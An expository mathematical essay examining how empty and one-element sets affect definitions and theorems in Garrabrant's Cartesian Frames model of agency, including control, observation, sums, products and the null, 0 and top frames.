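# Empty and one-element cases that break formal definitions of agency

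## Options, environments and partitions, and what an empty set does to a definition

Formal theories of agency are mathematical models of acting, choosing and knowing. Decision theorists use them to compare the acts open to a person, game theorists to work out what groups of players can bring about, and AI safety researchers to state what it would mean for a machine to control its surroundings. Most of these models describe an agent using sets of the things it can do, the circumstances it may face and the ways the world may turn out. People who write such definitions usually have in mind sets with several elements that matter, but the mathematics also allows sets with one element or none. A case is degenerate when a set used in the definition is empty, has one element, or makes no difference to the outcome. Definitions that otherwise agree can differ in these cases, and theorems can fail.

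### An umbrella in a two-by-two matrix

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models agency with a set W of possible worlds, a set A of options, a set E of environments, and a rule that gives a world for each pair of an option and an environment. An option is a way the agent can choose to be, and an environment is a way everything outside the agent can be. The notation a·e stands for the world that results from option a in environment e. Together, A, E and the rule make up a Cartesian frame over W.

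*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the same object to philosophers as a generalised decision matrix, the table of acts and states familiar from decision theory. It puts no limit on the size of A or E, in order to allow infinite matrices, but this also allows empty ones.

In Garrabrant's first example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. The agent's options are A = {u, n}, for umbrella or no umbrella, and the environments are E = {r, s}, for rain or sun. There are four worlds, W = {ur, us, nr, ns}.

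| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| **u (umbrella)** | ur | us |
| **n (no umbrella)** | nr | ns |

A set S of worlds stands for a property the world may have; {ur, us} is the property that the agent has an umbrella. The agent can ensure S if it has one option that puts the world in S whatever the environment is. In symbols, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all":

∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∈ S

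On the matrix, this means that at least one row lies entirely inside S. W has sixteen subsets, and the agent can ensure seven of them: {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, and the five larger sets that contain one of these. It controls S if it can ensure both S and its complement. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} meet this condition, which is the right result because the agent decides about the umbrella but not the weather.

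The other common object is the partition, a division of a set into nonempty, non-overlapping parts that together cover it. The parts {ur, nr} and {us, ns} sort the four worlds by weather. Theorists use partitions to represent a question, a thing an agent might observe, or a choice that one member of a team makes and another completes. Garrabrant and colleagues represent the last of these with functions that pick one element from each part. The weather partition has 2 × 2 = 4 such functions. If a partition could include an empty part, it would have no such functions, because there would be nothing to pick from that part. The construction therefore depends on the easily overlooked requirement that every part be nonempty.

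### "For all" and "there is" over an empty set

"Every e in E has property P" is true exactly when E contains no counterexample. An empty E contains none, so the statement is true for any P. Logicians call this vacuous truth. For example, if an umbrella stand is empty, every umbrella in it is black, and every umbrella in it is white. "There is an e in E with property P" is false for any P when E is empty.

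Counting "every umbrella in the stand is black" as true when the stand is empty is better than the alternatives, though it can look arbitrary. "Not every umbrella in the stand is black" ought to mean the same as "some umbrella in the stand is not black", and under this convention both are false when the stand is empty. Also, taking an umbrella out of the stand should never turn "every umbrella in the stand is black" from true to false, even if it is the last one.

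When a set is empty, we can't infer "some" from "all". Aristotle's logic allowed this inference, but modern logic allows it only when the set has at least one member. Standard logic requires a non-empty domain of discourse, but particular sets such as A and E can still be empty. A proof that uses the step "this holds in every environment, so take one of them" therefore works for the umbrella example but fails when there are no environments.

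An agent can ensure a subset of worlds if there is an option that leads to a world in that subset for all environments. Removing options from the matrix therefore never adds to the subsets the agent can ensure, and removing environments never takes any away. The table below counts how many of the sixteen subsets of the same four worlds the agent can ensure as the sets of options and environments shrink.

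| | rain and sun | rain only | no environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella or none** | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| **umbrella only** | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **no options** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers make sense except in the last column and the last row. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) states that adding options or removing environments never shrinks what an agent can ensure. Removing the sun leaves the agent less to guard against, so the count rises from 7 to 12. If the rain is removed as well, the agent can ensure all sixteen subsets, even the empty one, a property that no world has. This is because a row without entries lies inside every set. An agent with no options cannot ensure even W, the property that every world has, because ensuring anything takes an option. The null frame, in the bottom right corner, has neither options nor environments. Its count is also zero, because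 the outer "there is" in the definition requires an option.

Turn the statement round and the pattern reverses. To deny that the agent can ensure S is to say that every option fails in some environment:

∀a ∈ A ∃e ∈ E: a·e ∉ S

The claim that every option fails in some environment is true if an agent has no options, but false if it has options and no environments. The claim that every option fails in *every* environment is true in both cases. So for an agent with options and no environments, it is true both that some option always succeeds and that every option always fails. These claims don't contradict each other, because there are no environments in which an option could succeed or fail, but a reader who sees only one of them will get the wrong idea of what the agent can do. The same problem affects reassuring sentences such as "every option open to this system is harmless", which is true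 of any system with no options.

### Empty functions and empty minima

A function from X to Y assigns exactly one element of Y to each element of X. If X has m elements and Y has k, there are k^m such functions. If the umbrella agent looks outside before it decides, its options become policies, which are functions from {r, s} to {u, n}. There are 2² = 4 of them: always carry, never carry, carry only in rain, and carry only in sun.

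If there is no weather to observe, the formula gives 2⁰ = 1. The agent still has one policy, the empty function, which makes no assignments. There is exactly one function from the empty set to any given set. If there are two kinds of weather but no acts, there are 0² = 0 policies, because a policy would have to assign an act to each kind of weather. If there is neither weather nor acts, the count is 0⁰ = 1, because the empty function is again the only policy.

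When a theorist builds the option set from acts and observations, an agent that cannot do anything may have either no options or one, depending on whether it has anything to observe. As the table of counts shows, this can determine whether the agent ensures nothing or everything.

Proofs also regularly use empty functions. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the next post in Garrabrant's series, compares agents using morphisms. A morphism from a frame C to a frame D is a pair of functions, one mapping options in C to options in D, and the other mapping environments in D to environments in C. For every option in C and environment in D, combining the option with the mapped environment must give the same world as combining the mapped option with the original environment. If there is a morphism from C to D, the agent of D is in a certain sense at least as strong as the agent of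 C.

The frame called 0 has no options and one environment. There is exactly one morphism from 0 to any frame. It is the empty function on options, and it sends every environment of the other frame to 0's single environment. The requirement about matching worlds holds vacuously because there are no options to check. This makes 0 the weakest agent of all, which is a sensible result even though every step about options in the proof is vacuous.

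Minima and maxima follow rules similar to those for quantifiers. Suppose the four worlds have values of 2 for ur, 1 for us, 0 for nr and 3 for ns. The worst value is 1 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so the best value the agent can guarantee is 1, the greatest of the row minima. An empty set of numbers has no least element, so mathematicians use the greatest lower bound instead. Every number is vacuously a lower bound of the empty set, so its greatest lower bound is plus infinity. Similarly, its least upper bound is minus infinity. Each option therefore guarantees plus infinity when there are no environments, and the best guarantee is minus infinity when there are no options.

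These conventions agree with the rules for "all" and "some". Guaranteeing a value of at least t means ensuring the set of worlds worth at least t, and the infinities match the 16s and 0s in the table. However, the "least" element of an empty set is now larger than its "greatest", so an argument that relies on the minimum never exceeding the maximum requires a set with at least one element. On a scale from 0 to 1, as for probabilities, 1 and 0 replace the infinities. The empty case is then easier to miss, because a probability of 1 can look like an ordinary result, while an unexpected infinity looks suspicious.

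### Empty, single, or idle

Nothing is vacuous over a one-element set, but "all" and "some" mean the same thing, so distinctions that depend on the difference disappear. For example, the property {ur, ns} means having an umbrella exactly when it rains. Some option achieves it in each kind of weather, but no single option achieves it in both. If rain is the only environment, the option that achieves it in rain achieves it in every environment, and the distinction is lost. Examples with one environment therefore can't reveal that a definition has its quantifiers in the wrong order.

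One-element sets also produce the agents with the least and the most control over which world results. *Biextensional Equivalence*, another post in the series, describes the agent with a single option as a bystander who watches which world the environment brings about. If the two sides are swapped, so that the environment has a single element and the agent has one option for each world, the agent picks the world.

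A set may also have many elements that make no difference. If the agent has a black umbrella and a blue one, and the model's worlds do not record colour, the matrix has three rows, two of them identical. Garrabrant and colleagues count such options as the same act and delete the duplicates, along with any duplicate columns. If all the rows are identical, the agent is still a bystander, however many options it has.

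Whether this happens depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If W recorded only the weather, both rows of the umbrella matrix would read "rain, sun", and the deletion would leave one option. In their own example, an agent may or may not ask for chocolate as a snack, in four environments that differ in which fruit is on offer and whether there is any chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, the kind of fruit no longer matters and the four environments reduce to two.

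An agent's options can make no difference in one environment but matter in others. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella matrix, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born and every row has the same entry. None of the sets is empty or has one element, but the agent no longer controls anything. Every set of worlds it can ensure contains the meteor world, so it can't also ensure that set's complement.

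Two options count as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment, so when there are no environments, all options count as the same. A frame with a hundred options and no environments therefore reduces to the top frame ⊤, which has one option and no environments. In the same way, a frame with no options and many environments reduces to 0. Deleting duplicates never removes the last copy, so ⊤, 0 and the null frame remain distinct. *Biextensional Equivalence* proves that every frame with an empty side reduces to one of these three.

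### Two meanings of "singleton partition"

Writers use "singleton partition" for two nearly opposite things. One is the partition with a single part, the whole set, which in the umbrella example is {ur, us, nr, ns}. The other is the partition into single elements, {ur}, {us}, {nr} and {ns}. An agent that learns which part it is in learns nothing in the first case and everything the model contains in the second.

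The partition into single elements and the one-part partition are the same when the underlying set has exactly one element, but not when it is empty. The empty set's only partition has no parts. It is vacuously a partition into single elements, but it is not a one-part partition, because that part would have to be empty and the definition rules out empty parts.

### How ordinary operations produce empty sets

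Agents with no options arise as by-products of operations that theories of agency use to make new agents from old ones, since these operations can leave an empty set. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list compiled from Garrabrant's series, gives two simple examples of such operations. Committing to S keeps only the options that ensure S. If the umbrella agent commits to {ur, ns}, carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains, no option qualifies, and the result has two environments and no options. Assuming S keeps only the environments in which S holds whatever the agent does. If we assume {ur, us}, that the agent has an umbrella, neither rain nor sun qualifies, because the agent could leave the umbrella at home in both. The result has two options and no environments.

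Joining agents into a team gives a less obvious case. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a supervisor who takes over a mining robot and a drilling robot at once. An option for the team is a pair (a, b) of options, one for each member. An environment for the team must give each member an environment, so that both members always end up in the same world.

Suppose one member has an option a that ensures S and the other has an option b that ensures the complement of S. The team's options include the pair (a, b), and any environment would have to assign that pair a world both inside and outside S, so there are no environments. The same happens when an agent that controls anything forms a team with itself. For the umbrella agent, the team has four options, one of which is to carry the umbrella and also leave it behind, which is impossible in any world.

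The algebra of frames also uses empty sets. In the sum of two frames, the agent chooses which of two games to play, while in the product the environment chooses and the agent needs a plan for each. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a frame in which it is certain to rain and one in which it is certain to be sunny. Their product is the four-policy matrix of the agent who looks outside first. The frame 0 leaves any frame unchanged in a sum, as zero does in addition, and ⊤ does the same in a product. Forbidding empty sets would rule out both 0 and ⊤.

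## Control when the agent has no options or there are no environments

Ordinary operations on frames produce 0, ⊤ and sometimes null, so a theorem about control must either hold for these frames or exclude them. To determine which theorems hold, we need exact definitions of four things an agent can do with a set S of worlds: ensure it, prevent it, control it and observe it.

Let C be a Cartesian frame over W with options A and environments E. Garrabrant often uses the name of a frame for its agent, so "C ensures S" means that the agent of C can ensure S. The definitions below use this shorthand.

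- C ensures S if ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∈ S.
- C prevents S if ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∉ S.
- C controls S if C both ensures S and prevents S.
- C observes S if ∀a₀, a₁ ∈ A ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e = a₀·e when a·e ∈ S, and a·e = a₁·e when a·e ∉ S.

Preventing S is the same as ensuring its complement. An agent observes S if it can make its behaviour depend on S, meaning that for any two options, it has an option that matches the first inside S and the second outside S. This option may be one of the original two.

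Suppose the umbrella agent looks outside before deciding, and let S be {ur, nr}, the property that it is raining. Let a₀ be "always carry" and a₁ be "never carry". The policy "carry only in rain" leads to ur in the rain, as a₀ does, and to ns in the sun, as a₁ does. A suitable policy exists for every other pair of options too, so this agent observes the rain. The agent who decides without looking has only the options a₀ and a₁, and neither means carrying only in rain, so it does not observe the rain. It observes only ∅ and W, which every agent observes because the required policy is then just one of the two options in the pair.

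### The five smallest frames

Besides null, 0 and ⊤, the table includes the frames 1 and ⊥. In 1, the agent is a bystander with one option a, the environments are the worlds, and a·w = w. In ⊥, the agent picks the world. Its options are the worlds, there is one environment e, and w·e = w.

| Frame | Options | Environments | Ensures | Prevents | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **null** | none | none | nothing | nothing | nothing | every set |
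| **0** | none | one | nothing | nothing | nothing | every set |
| **⊤** | one | none | every set | every set | every set | every set |
| **1** | one | one per world | only W | only ∅ | nothing | every set |
| **⊥** | one per world | one | every set but ∅ | every set but W | every set but ∅ and W | only ∅ and W |

The rows for null and 0 are identical because the agent has no options in either case, so the number of environments makes no difference. Without an option, the agent cannot ensure or prevent anything. It does observe everything, because the condition for observing begins with "for any two options" and is vacuously true when there are none.

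⊤ has no environments, so its single option a vacuously ensures and prevents every set. The agent also observes every set, because the only pair of options is a and a, and a itself matches both.

The single row of 1 contains every world, so it lies inside S only if S is W and avoids S only if S is ∅. The bystander therefore controls nothing. Like the agent of ⊤, the bystander observes everything, because it has only one option and every conditional policy selects that option.

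In ⊥ each row consists of one world. The row for w lies inside S exactly when w is in S, so the agent ensures any nonempty set and prevents any set that leaves out at least one world. Now suppose that S is neither ∅ nor W, and choose a₀ outside S and a₁ inside it. An option that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it would have to lead to some world in the single environment e. If that world were in S, it would have to be a₀, which is outside S. If it were outside S, it would have to be a₁, which is inside S. So the agent lacks this option, and adding rows to the matrix could not supply it.

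If the set W contains only one world, 1 and ⊥ are the same frame, and their rows in the table agree. If W is empty, 1 becomes ⊤ and ⊥ becomes 0. One entry in the table is then wrong, because 1 controls ∅, which is also W.

Under the definition, ⊤ has no environments and so ensures every set, including ∅. Amending the definition so that an agent with no environments ensures nothing would conflict with the way the theory compares agents. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D ensures everything that C ensures. There is a morphism to ⊤ from every frame, including ⊥, which ensures every set except ∅. So ⊤ must ensure all of those sets too, which leaves only ∅ open to dispute.

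An agent ensures ∅, the property that no world has, only if it has at least one option and there are no environments. Such a frame is equivalent to ⊤, meaning that it reduces to ⊤ when we delete duplicates. We can therefore recognise ⊤ and its equivalents by checking whether the agent ensures ∅.

### Why no agent observes what it controls

The umbrella agent who first looks outside controls four sets: having an umbrella, not having one, carrying one exactly when it rains, and carrying one exactly when it is sunny. The agent also observes four sets: rain, sun, ∅ and W. No set is in both lists. Garrabrant states the general result that if E is nonempty, no set is both controlled and observed by the same agent.

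The proof uses the lemma that if C observes S, then every column of the matrix lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e is mixed, with a₀·e outside S and a₁·e inside. Because C observes S, there is an option a that matches a₀ wherever a's outcome is in S and matches a₁ everywhere else. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is not in S. If a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed. This is the same argument that ruled out observation in ⊥, applied to one column at a time.

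Suppose C controls S. Then one option puts the world in S in every environment, and another keeps it out of S in every environment. Take any environment e. Its column contains a world in S and a world outside S, so the column is mixed and C does not observe S.

The proof needs E to be nonempty at the step "take any environment". ⊤ has no environments, so it has no columns and none can be mixed. The lemma that every column lies inside S or outside it still holds vacuously. The theorem fails for every S, because the agent of ⊤ both controls and observes every set of worlds.

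In the talk, the hypothesis is that E is nonempty. In the later post, Garrabrant assumes instead that C is not equivalent to ⊤, and calls the result slightly stronger. A frame with no environments is equivalent to ⊤ if it has options and is null if it has none. The talk's hypothesis excludes both cases, while the post's allows null. The theorem still holds there because the agent controls nothing in null, so nothing can be both controlled and observed.

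The later hypothesis also cannot be weakened. If C is not equivalent to ⊤, then either E is nonempty, and the proof above applies, or C is null, and the result is immediate. If C is equivalent to ⊤, the agent both controls and observes every set, including ∅. So control and observation exclude each other in a frame if and only if the frame is not equivalent to ⊤. This condition means that if there is an option, there is an environment.

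A reader can check the condition "E is nonempty" at a glance and see exactly where the proof uses it. Applying "C is not equivalent to ⊤" requires knowing what equivalence does to empty frames, but it lets the theorem cover null, which is useful if a later proof by cases arrives there.

In the later post, Garrabrant reaches the exact hypothesis by a different route. He uses another definition of observing, on which C observes S if C is equivalent to a product of two frames, one with all its worlds in S and one with all its worlds outside. If the agent of such a product ensures S, the world must end up in S whichever half the environment picks. No environment in the half outside S could produce such a world, so that half has no environments. It does have an option, so it is equivalent to ⊤. If the agent also prevents S, the half inside S is equivalent to ⊤ for the same reason. The product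 of ⊤ with itself is ⊤, so a frame whose agent controls and observes the same set must be equivalent to ⊤. This proof derives the one exception as its conclusion, without having to pick an environment.

### Ensuring and observing the same set

Control requires both ensuring and preventing. If an agent only ensures S, it may also observe S, but the combination isn't worth much. Garrabrant defines the image of C as the set of worlds that appear somewhere in its matrix, and gives this theorem:

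C both ensures and observes S if and only if Image(C) ⊆ S and A is nonempty.

The agent can both ensure and observe only what will happen whatever anyone does. The same is true in the larger frame of the umbrella agent with the extra meteor column. If that agent looks outside before deciding, it can ensure nine of the 32 sets of worlds and observe eight, but W is the only set it can both ensure and observe.

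To prove the theorem from left to right, suppose C ensures and observes S. Some option ensures S, so A is nonempty. That option puts a world of S in every column, and by the lemma no column is mixed, so every column lies inside S and Image(C) ⊆ S. The argument requires no assumption about A or E. It holds even in ⊤, where the image is empty and so lies inside every S.

From right to left, suppose that Image(C) ⊆ S. The agent observes S because, for any options a₀ and a₁, a₀ itself meets the condition. It matches a₀ inside S, and it never has to match a₁ because no world in the image lies outside S. If A is nonempty, any option in it ensures S. If A is empty, there is no option to ensure S, so only this step of the theorem needs a nonempty A. In 0 and null, the image is empty and therefore lies inside every S, so the agent observes every S but ensures none. An outcome can thus be inevitable,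 in the sense that no entry of the matrix lies outside it, even though the agent cannot ensure it.

The later post proves only the left-to-right direction, which it describes as the important one, so it does not need the condition on A. That direction also gives a short proof of the exact version of the exclusion theorem. Suppose C controls and observes S. Swapping a₀ and a₁ in the definition shows that C also observes the complement of S, and C ensures that complement because it prevents S. The image therefore lies inside both S and its complement, so it is empty. Since C ensures something, it has at least one option, so its matrix has a row. A matrix with a row but no entries has no columns, so the frame is equivalent to ⊤.

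### Adding a game with no options and no environments

In the sum of two frames, written C ⊕ D, the agent chooses which of two games to play. If C has options A and environments E, and D has options B and environments F, then the sum's options are those in A together with those in B. Its environments are the pairs (e, f), because an environment has to determine what would happen in either game. In the environment (e, f), an option a from A gives a·e and an option b from B gives b·f.

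An agent who may play either game ought to ensure exactly what it could ensure in one of them. Garrabrant proves this on the condition that neither frame is null:

Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D)

Here Ensure(C) is the collection of all sets that C ensures. To see what goes wrong without the condition, let C have one option a and one environment e, with a·e = w. Then C ensures only the sets that contain w, and the null frame ensures nothing. Their sum has the option a but no environments, because each environment would have to be a pair whose second member comes from the empty set. The sum is therefore ⊤, which ensures every set of worlds, including those without w that C could not ensure.

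The same thing happens to the umbrella agent. Adding null to its frame keeps both options but removes rain and sun, and the number of sets the agent ensures rises from 7 to 16. Null has no options to add, so the increase comes entirely from removing the environments. Adding 0, which also has no options, changes nothing, because its one environment pairs with rain and with sun and leaves two columns. Of the two frames, only 0 behaves like a game the agent cannot play.

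If an option a from A ensures S in the sum, then a·e is in S for every pair (e, f). To conclude in the proof that a·e is in S for every e, we need each e to occur in some pair, so F must be nonempty. If F is empty but D has an option, D ensures every set, so both sides of the equation contain every set. The only remaining case is when D has neither options nor environments.

The condition that neither frame is null excludes more cases than it has to, unlike the hypothesis that C is not equivalent to ⊤. If D is null and C has no options, the sum is also null, and the equation still holds because both sides are empty. If D is null and C has options but no environments, it also holds because both sides contain every set. The equation fails exactly when one frame is null and the other has at least one option and at least one environment. Excluding only those cases would make the theorem awkward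 to state, so "neither is null" is a reasonable simplification.

The corresponding result for products needs no condition. In C & D the agent's options are pairs (a, b), a plan for each game. The pair ensures S exactly when a ensures S in C and b ensures S in D. Such a pair exists exactly when such an a and such a b both exist, even if A or B is empty. So C & D ensures exactly the sets that both C and D ensure. In the sum, the pairs come under "for all", so if the second set is empty there are no pairs to check, and an option that fails to ensure S in the first game still counts as ensuring it in the sum.

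Garrabrant calls the condition on sums "annoying" and not very informative, and suggests thinking of null as "not a real Cartesian frame". This attitude has some merit, even if null stays in the theory, because the sum or product of two frames other than null is never null. A reader who starts with other frames and uses only these two operations will not meet the exception. The same reasoning does not apply to ⊤, because the sum of ⊤ with any frame except null is again a frame with options and no environments, and its agent ensures everything.

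### Two claims with the proof "Trivial"

Some statements about control hold in every degenerate case without any condition. The dual of a frame C, written C*, swaps the agent and the environment and so turns the rows of the matrix into columns. Garrabrant claims that no set is both among those that C ensures and among those that C* prevents:

Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C*) = ∅

The proof consists only of the word "Trivial", which is fair here. If C ensures S, there is an option a such that a·e is in S for every e. If C* prevents S, there is an environment e such that a·e is outside S for every a. Combining that option with that environment would produce a world that is both in S and outside it, which is impossible.

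Like the argument about control and observation, this one finds a single matrix entry with contradictory properties. But controlling S supplies two options and no environment, so the earlier proof had to get an environment from somewhere else. Here both sides of the claim assert that something exists, one supplying the row and the other the column, so at least one side is false if A or E is empty. For example, ⊤ ensures every set, but its dual, 0, prevents nothing.

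The claim doesn't imply that, for every set of outcomes, either some option ensures it or some environment prevents it. For example, when the umbrella agent doesn't look outside, no option ensures {ur, ns} (carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains), and no weather prevents it.

The same post originally contained another claim with a one-word proof. It said that the sum of two frames controls exactly the sets that one or the other controls, provided that neither frame is null:

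Ctrl(C ⊕ D) = Ctrl(C) ∪ Ctrl(D)

In a comment below the post, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, x and y. The matrix of C has rows (y, x) and (x, x), and the matrix of D has rows (x, y) and (y, y). The second option in C ensures {x}, but no option in C ensures {y}, so C does not control {x}. In D the roles are reversed: the second option ensures {y}, and no option ensures {x}. Neither agent controls anything. This is their sum, with a₁ and a₂ for the options of C, and b₁ and b₂ for those of D:

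| | e₁, f₁ | e₁, f₂ | e₂, f₁ | e₂, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | y | y | x | x |
| **a₂** | x | x | x | x |
| **b₁** | x | y | x | y |
| **b₂** | y | y | y | y |

The row for a₂ contains only x, and the row for b₂ contains only y. The agent of the sum can therefore ensure {x} by playing one game and prevent it by playing the other, so it controls {x}.

Neither frame in this example is degenerate. Each has two options and two environments, and neither matrix has duplicate rows or columns. The claim was false even though it excluded the null frame, a condition that the result about ensuring needs. The mistake lies in how "or" combines with "and". An agent controls a set if it can ensure the set and can also ensure its complement, and an agent with a choice of games can ensure the set in one game and the complement in the other.

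The post's definition of control contains a still simpler counterexample. Under that definition, C controls a set S if there is a morphism to C from the sum of two one-option frames, one confined to S and the other to the complement of S. When S is neither ∅ nor W, the sum controls S, as the definition intends, but neither one-option frame controls anything.

Garrabrant thanked Kumar, deleted the claim and blamed "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". Early versions of the theory dealt only with what agents can ensure, and the corresponding claim about ensuring is true. Control became the focus much later.

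## Observation: where eight equivalent definitions come apart

So far, observing has meant observing one set of worlds at a time. Later in the series, Garrabrant considers questions with any finite number of answers. He represents such a question as a partition V = {S₁, …, Sₙ} of W, where each part contains the worlds that share an answer. He gives eight definitions of what it means for an agent to observe V, and gives proofs that they are equivalent. The definitions agree about ordinary agents, but they disagree when there are no worlds, and one of them gives the wrong answer for the null frame.

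The definitions come in four pairs. We can compare them using two versions of the umbrella agent, one who looks outside before deciding and has four options, and one who decides without looking and has two. The question is whether it is raining, so the parts of V are {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. Under a good definition, only the agent who looks should count as observing V.

### Copying a different option for each answer

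The simplest definition reuses the old one. The agent observes V if it observes each part of V.

The conditional policies definition handles all the parts at once. A plan f assigns one of the agent's options to each part, and the agent observes V if it can carry out every plan with a single option. In symbols, with v(w) for the part that contains w:

∀f: V → A ∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e = f(v(a·e))·e

The check for an option a in an environment e starts with the world a·e. The plan assigns an option to the part containing that world, and that option must lead to the same world in e.

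The agent who looks has four options and can assign one to each of the two parts, rain and sun, which makes 4² = 16 plans. One plan is to copy "carry only in sun" if it rains and "carry only in rain" if it is sunny. The umbrella stays at home either way, so "never carry" fulfils this plan. Each option fulfils four of the sixteen plans. The agent who doesn't look has two options and so 2² = 4 plans, but neither option fulfils the two plans that treat rain and sun differently.

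An agent that observes each part separately can build an option for any plan in stages. With three parts, it first finds an option that matches f(S₂) inside S₂ and f(S₃) outside S₂. It then finds a second option that matches f(S₁) inside S₁ and the first option outside S₁. This second option follows the plan in all three parts.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the series for the Alignment Newsletter, compares observables with the inputs of a neural network. If we think of the network as choosing its own parameters, and so which function to compute, its output can depend on the input in any way. Shah also points out that the standard is strict, since an agent that lacks an option for even one plan does not observe V at all.

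### Cutting the matrix up by columns

The additive definitions use the product &, in which the environment chooses the game and the agent needs a plan for each game. In the first version, the agent of C observes V if C is equivalent to a product C₁ & … & Cₙ in which all the worlds of each Cᵢ lie in Sᵢ. The second version, which Garrabrant calls the assuming definition, also requires each Cᵢ to be the frame that results from assuming Sᵢ, which means keeping only the environments where Sᵢ holds whatever the agent does.

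For the agent who looks, assuming rain and assuming sun each leave one column. After we delete duplicate rows, the product of these columns is the original four-row matrix. For the agent who doesn't look, the columns and their product are the same, but the original matrix has only two rows, so the test fails.

The test also fails if the agent controls the answer. Suppose the question is whether the agent has an umbrella. Neither rain nor sun settles this, so assuming either answer deletes every column. The product of the pieces is then equivalent to ⊤ and does not recover the original frame.

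An agent with no options needs separate treatment, which Garrabrant gives in an earlier proof about a single set S. Normally, if the agent observes S, each column belongs either to S or to its complement. Without options, every column vacuously belongs to both, so the two pieces overlap completely. The null frame has no columns, and null & null is null. The frame 0 has one column, which appears in both pieces, so the product has two identical columns, and deleting one gives back 0. Both frames therefore satisfy the definition.

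### A team with one member for each answer

The multiplicative definitions treat the agent as a team. An agent is powerless outside S if its choice makes no difference whenever the world ends up outside S:

∀e ∈ E ∀a₀, a₁ ∈ A: if a₀·e ∉ S, then a₀·e = a₁·e

The frame of the team formed from C and D is the tensor product C ⊗ D. The agent of C observes V if C is equivalent to C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ, where the agent of each Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ.

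The constructive version again gives a way to build the members. For each part Sᵢ, let Tᵢ be the set of worlds that appear in the matrix of C but lie outside Sᵢ. Let 1_T be the frame of a bystander who has a single option and faces one environment for each world in T. Then Cᵢ is the product of 1_Tᵢ with the frame obtained by assuming Sᵢ. So the member for Sᵢ either acts in a situation where Sᵢ holds or receives some world from outside Sᵢ.

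This is the member of the umbrella team that is responsible for rain:

| | r (rain) | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carry if it rains** | ur | us | ns |
| **don't carry if it rains** | nr | us | ns |

The member responsible for sun has a similar matrix, with the columns s, ur and nr. The team has four options, one for each pair of choices. An environment for the team must put both members in the same world, and only two environments do. In the first, it is raining. The rain member picks between ur and nr, and the sun member receives whichever world results. In the second, it is sunny, and the roles are reversed. The team therefore has the same matrix as the agent who looks.

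Garrabrant calls the additive view updateful and the multiplicative view updateless. In an additive definition, each piece of the agent is promised that the world will be in its part, as if the other worlds did not exist. In a multiplicative definition, the other worlds still exist, and each member is promised only that its choices won't affect them. He prefers the multiplicative view, although it is more complicated, because he thinks it handles approximate observation better, since it makes sense to speak of a team member that has a very small effect on worlds outside its part. The definition that fails is one of the two he prefers.

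### Handing the answer over and back

The last pair of definitions uses two operations that move a choice between agent and environment. Internalising V gives the agent whatever choice of answer the environment had, and externalising V does the reverse. In Shah's example, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalise the first decision, the environment decides whether Alice cooks, and she has to have both a recipe and a restaurant ready.

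Garrabrant and colleagues give formulas for both operations. If F is a partition of the environments, E/F is the set of functions that pick one environment from each part of F. If B is a partition of the options, A/B is the set of functions that pick one option from each part of B.

| | Options | Environments | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internalise** | pairs (f, a) of a part of F and an option | functions q in E/F | a·q(f) |
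| **Externalise** | functions q in A/B | pairs (b, e) of a part of B and an environment | q(b)·e |

To apply these to a question V, we put two environments in the same part of F if, for each option, both give the same answer. We put two options in the same part of B if, in each environment, both give the same answer.

Under the constructive definition, the agent of C observes V if A is empty, or if internalising V and then externalising it gives back a frame equivalent to C. The nonconstructive definition only requires C to be equivalent to something the two operations can produce from some frame.

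For the agent who looks, internalising the weather gives 4 × 2 = 8 options and one environment. After we delete duplicates, four options remain, one for each world. Externalising the weather then groups these options into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. The environment picks a group, and each of the agent's options is a choice of one world from each group, which gives the original four-row matrix. The agent who doesn't look also has one option for each world after internalising, so externalising gives it four policies instead of its original two.

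If the question is whether the agent has an umbrella, internalising does nothing to the agent who doesn't look, because the environment doesn't affect the answer. Externalising then removes the agent's only choice and leaves it with nothing to decide. Internalising and then externalising gives the agent too many options in one case and too few in the other, and neither result counts as observing.

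The definition needs the exception "either A is empty" because externalising any question from an agent with no options gives ⊤. The empty set's only partition has no parts, so A/B contains only the empty function, and there are no pairs (b, e). The result has one option and no environments, which is ⊤. Internalising first doesn't help, because the agent still has no options afterwards. Both 0 and null therefore start the round trip with an agent that can't ensure anything and end it with one that ensures everything.

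The nonconstructive version needs the clause too. Every part of B has something to pick, so an externalised frame always has at least one option. Without the clause, an agent with no options would therefore observe no question under this pair of definitions, but every question under the definition from subsets.

### When there are no worlds

If an agent has no options and a question has at least one answer, there are no plans, so the agent can vacuously carry out all of them. If there are no answers either, there is one plan, the empty function. The definition requires an option that carries out this plan, and the agent doesn't have one.

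This happens only when W is empty, because a nonempty W has at least one part in any partition. The definition from subsets gives the opposite result, because it requires the agent to observe every part of V, and V has no parts.

An empty W also means that the matrix has no entries, so either A or E is empty. If the agent has options, there are no environments, and any option vacuously carries out the empty plan. The two definitions therefore differ only for agents without options.

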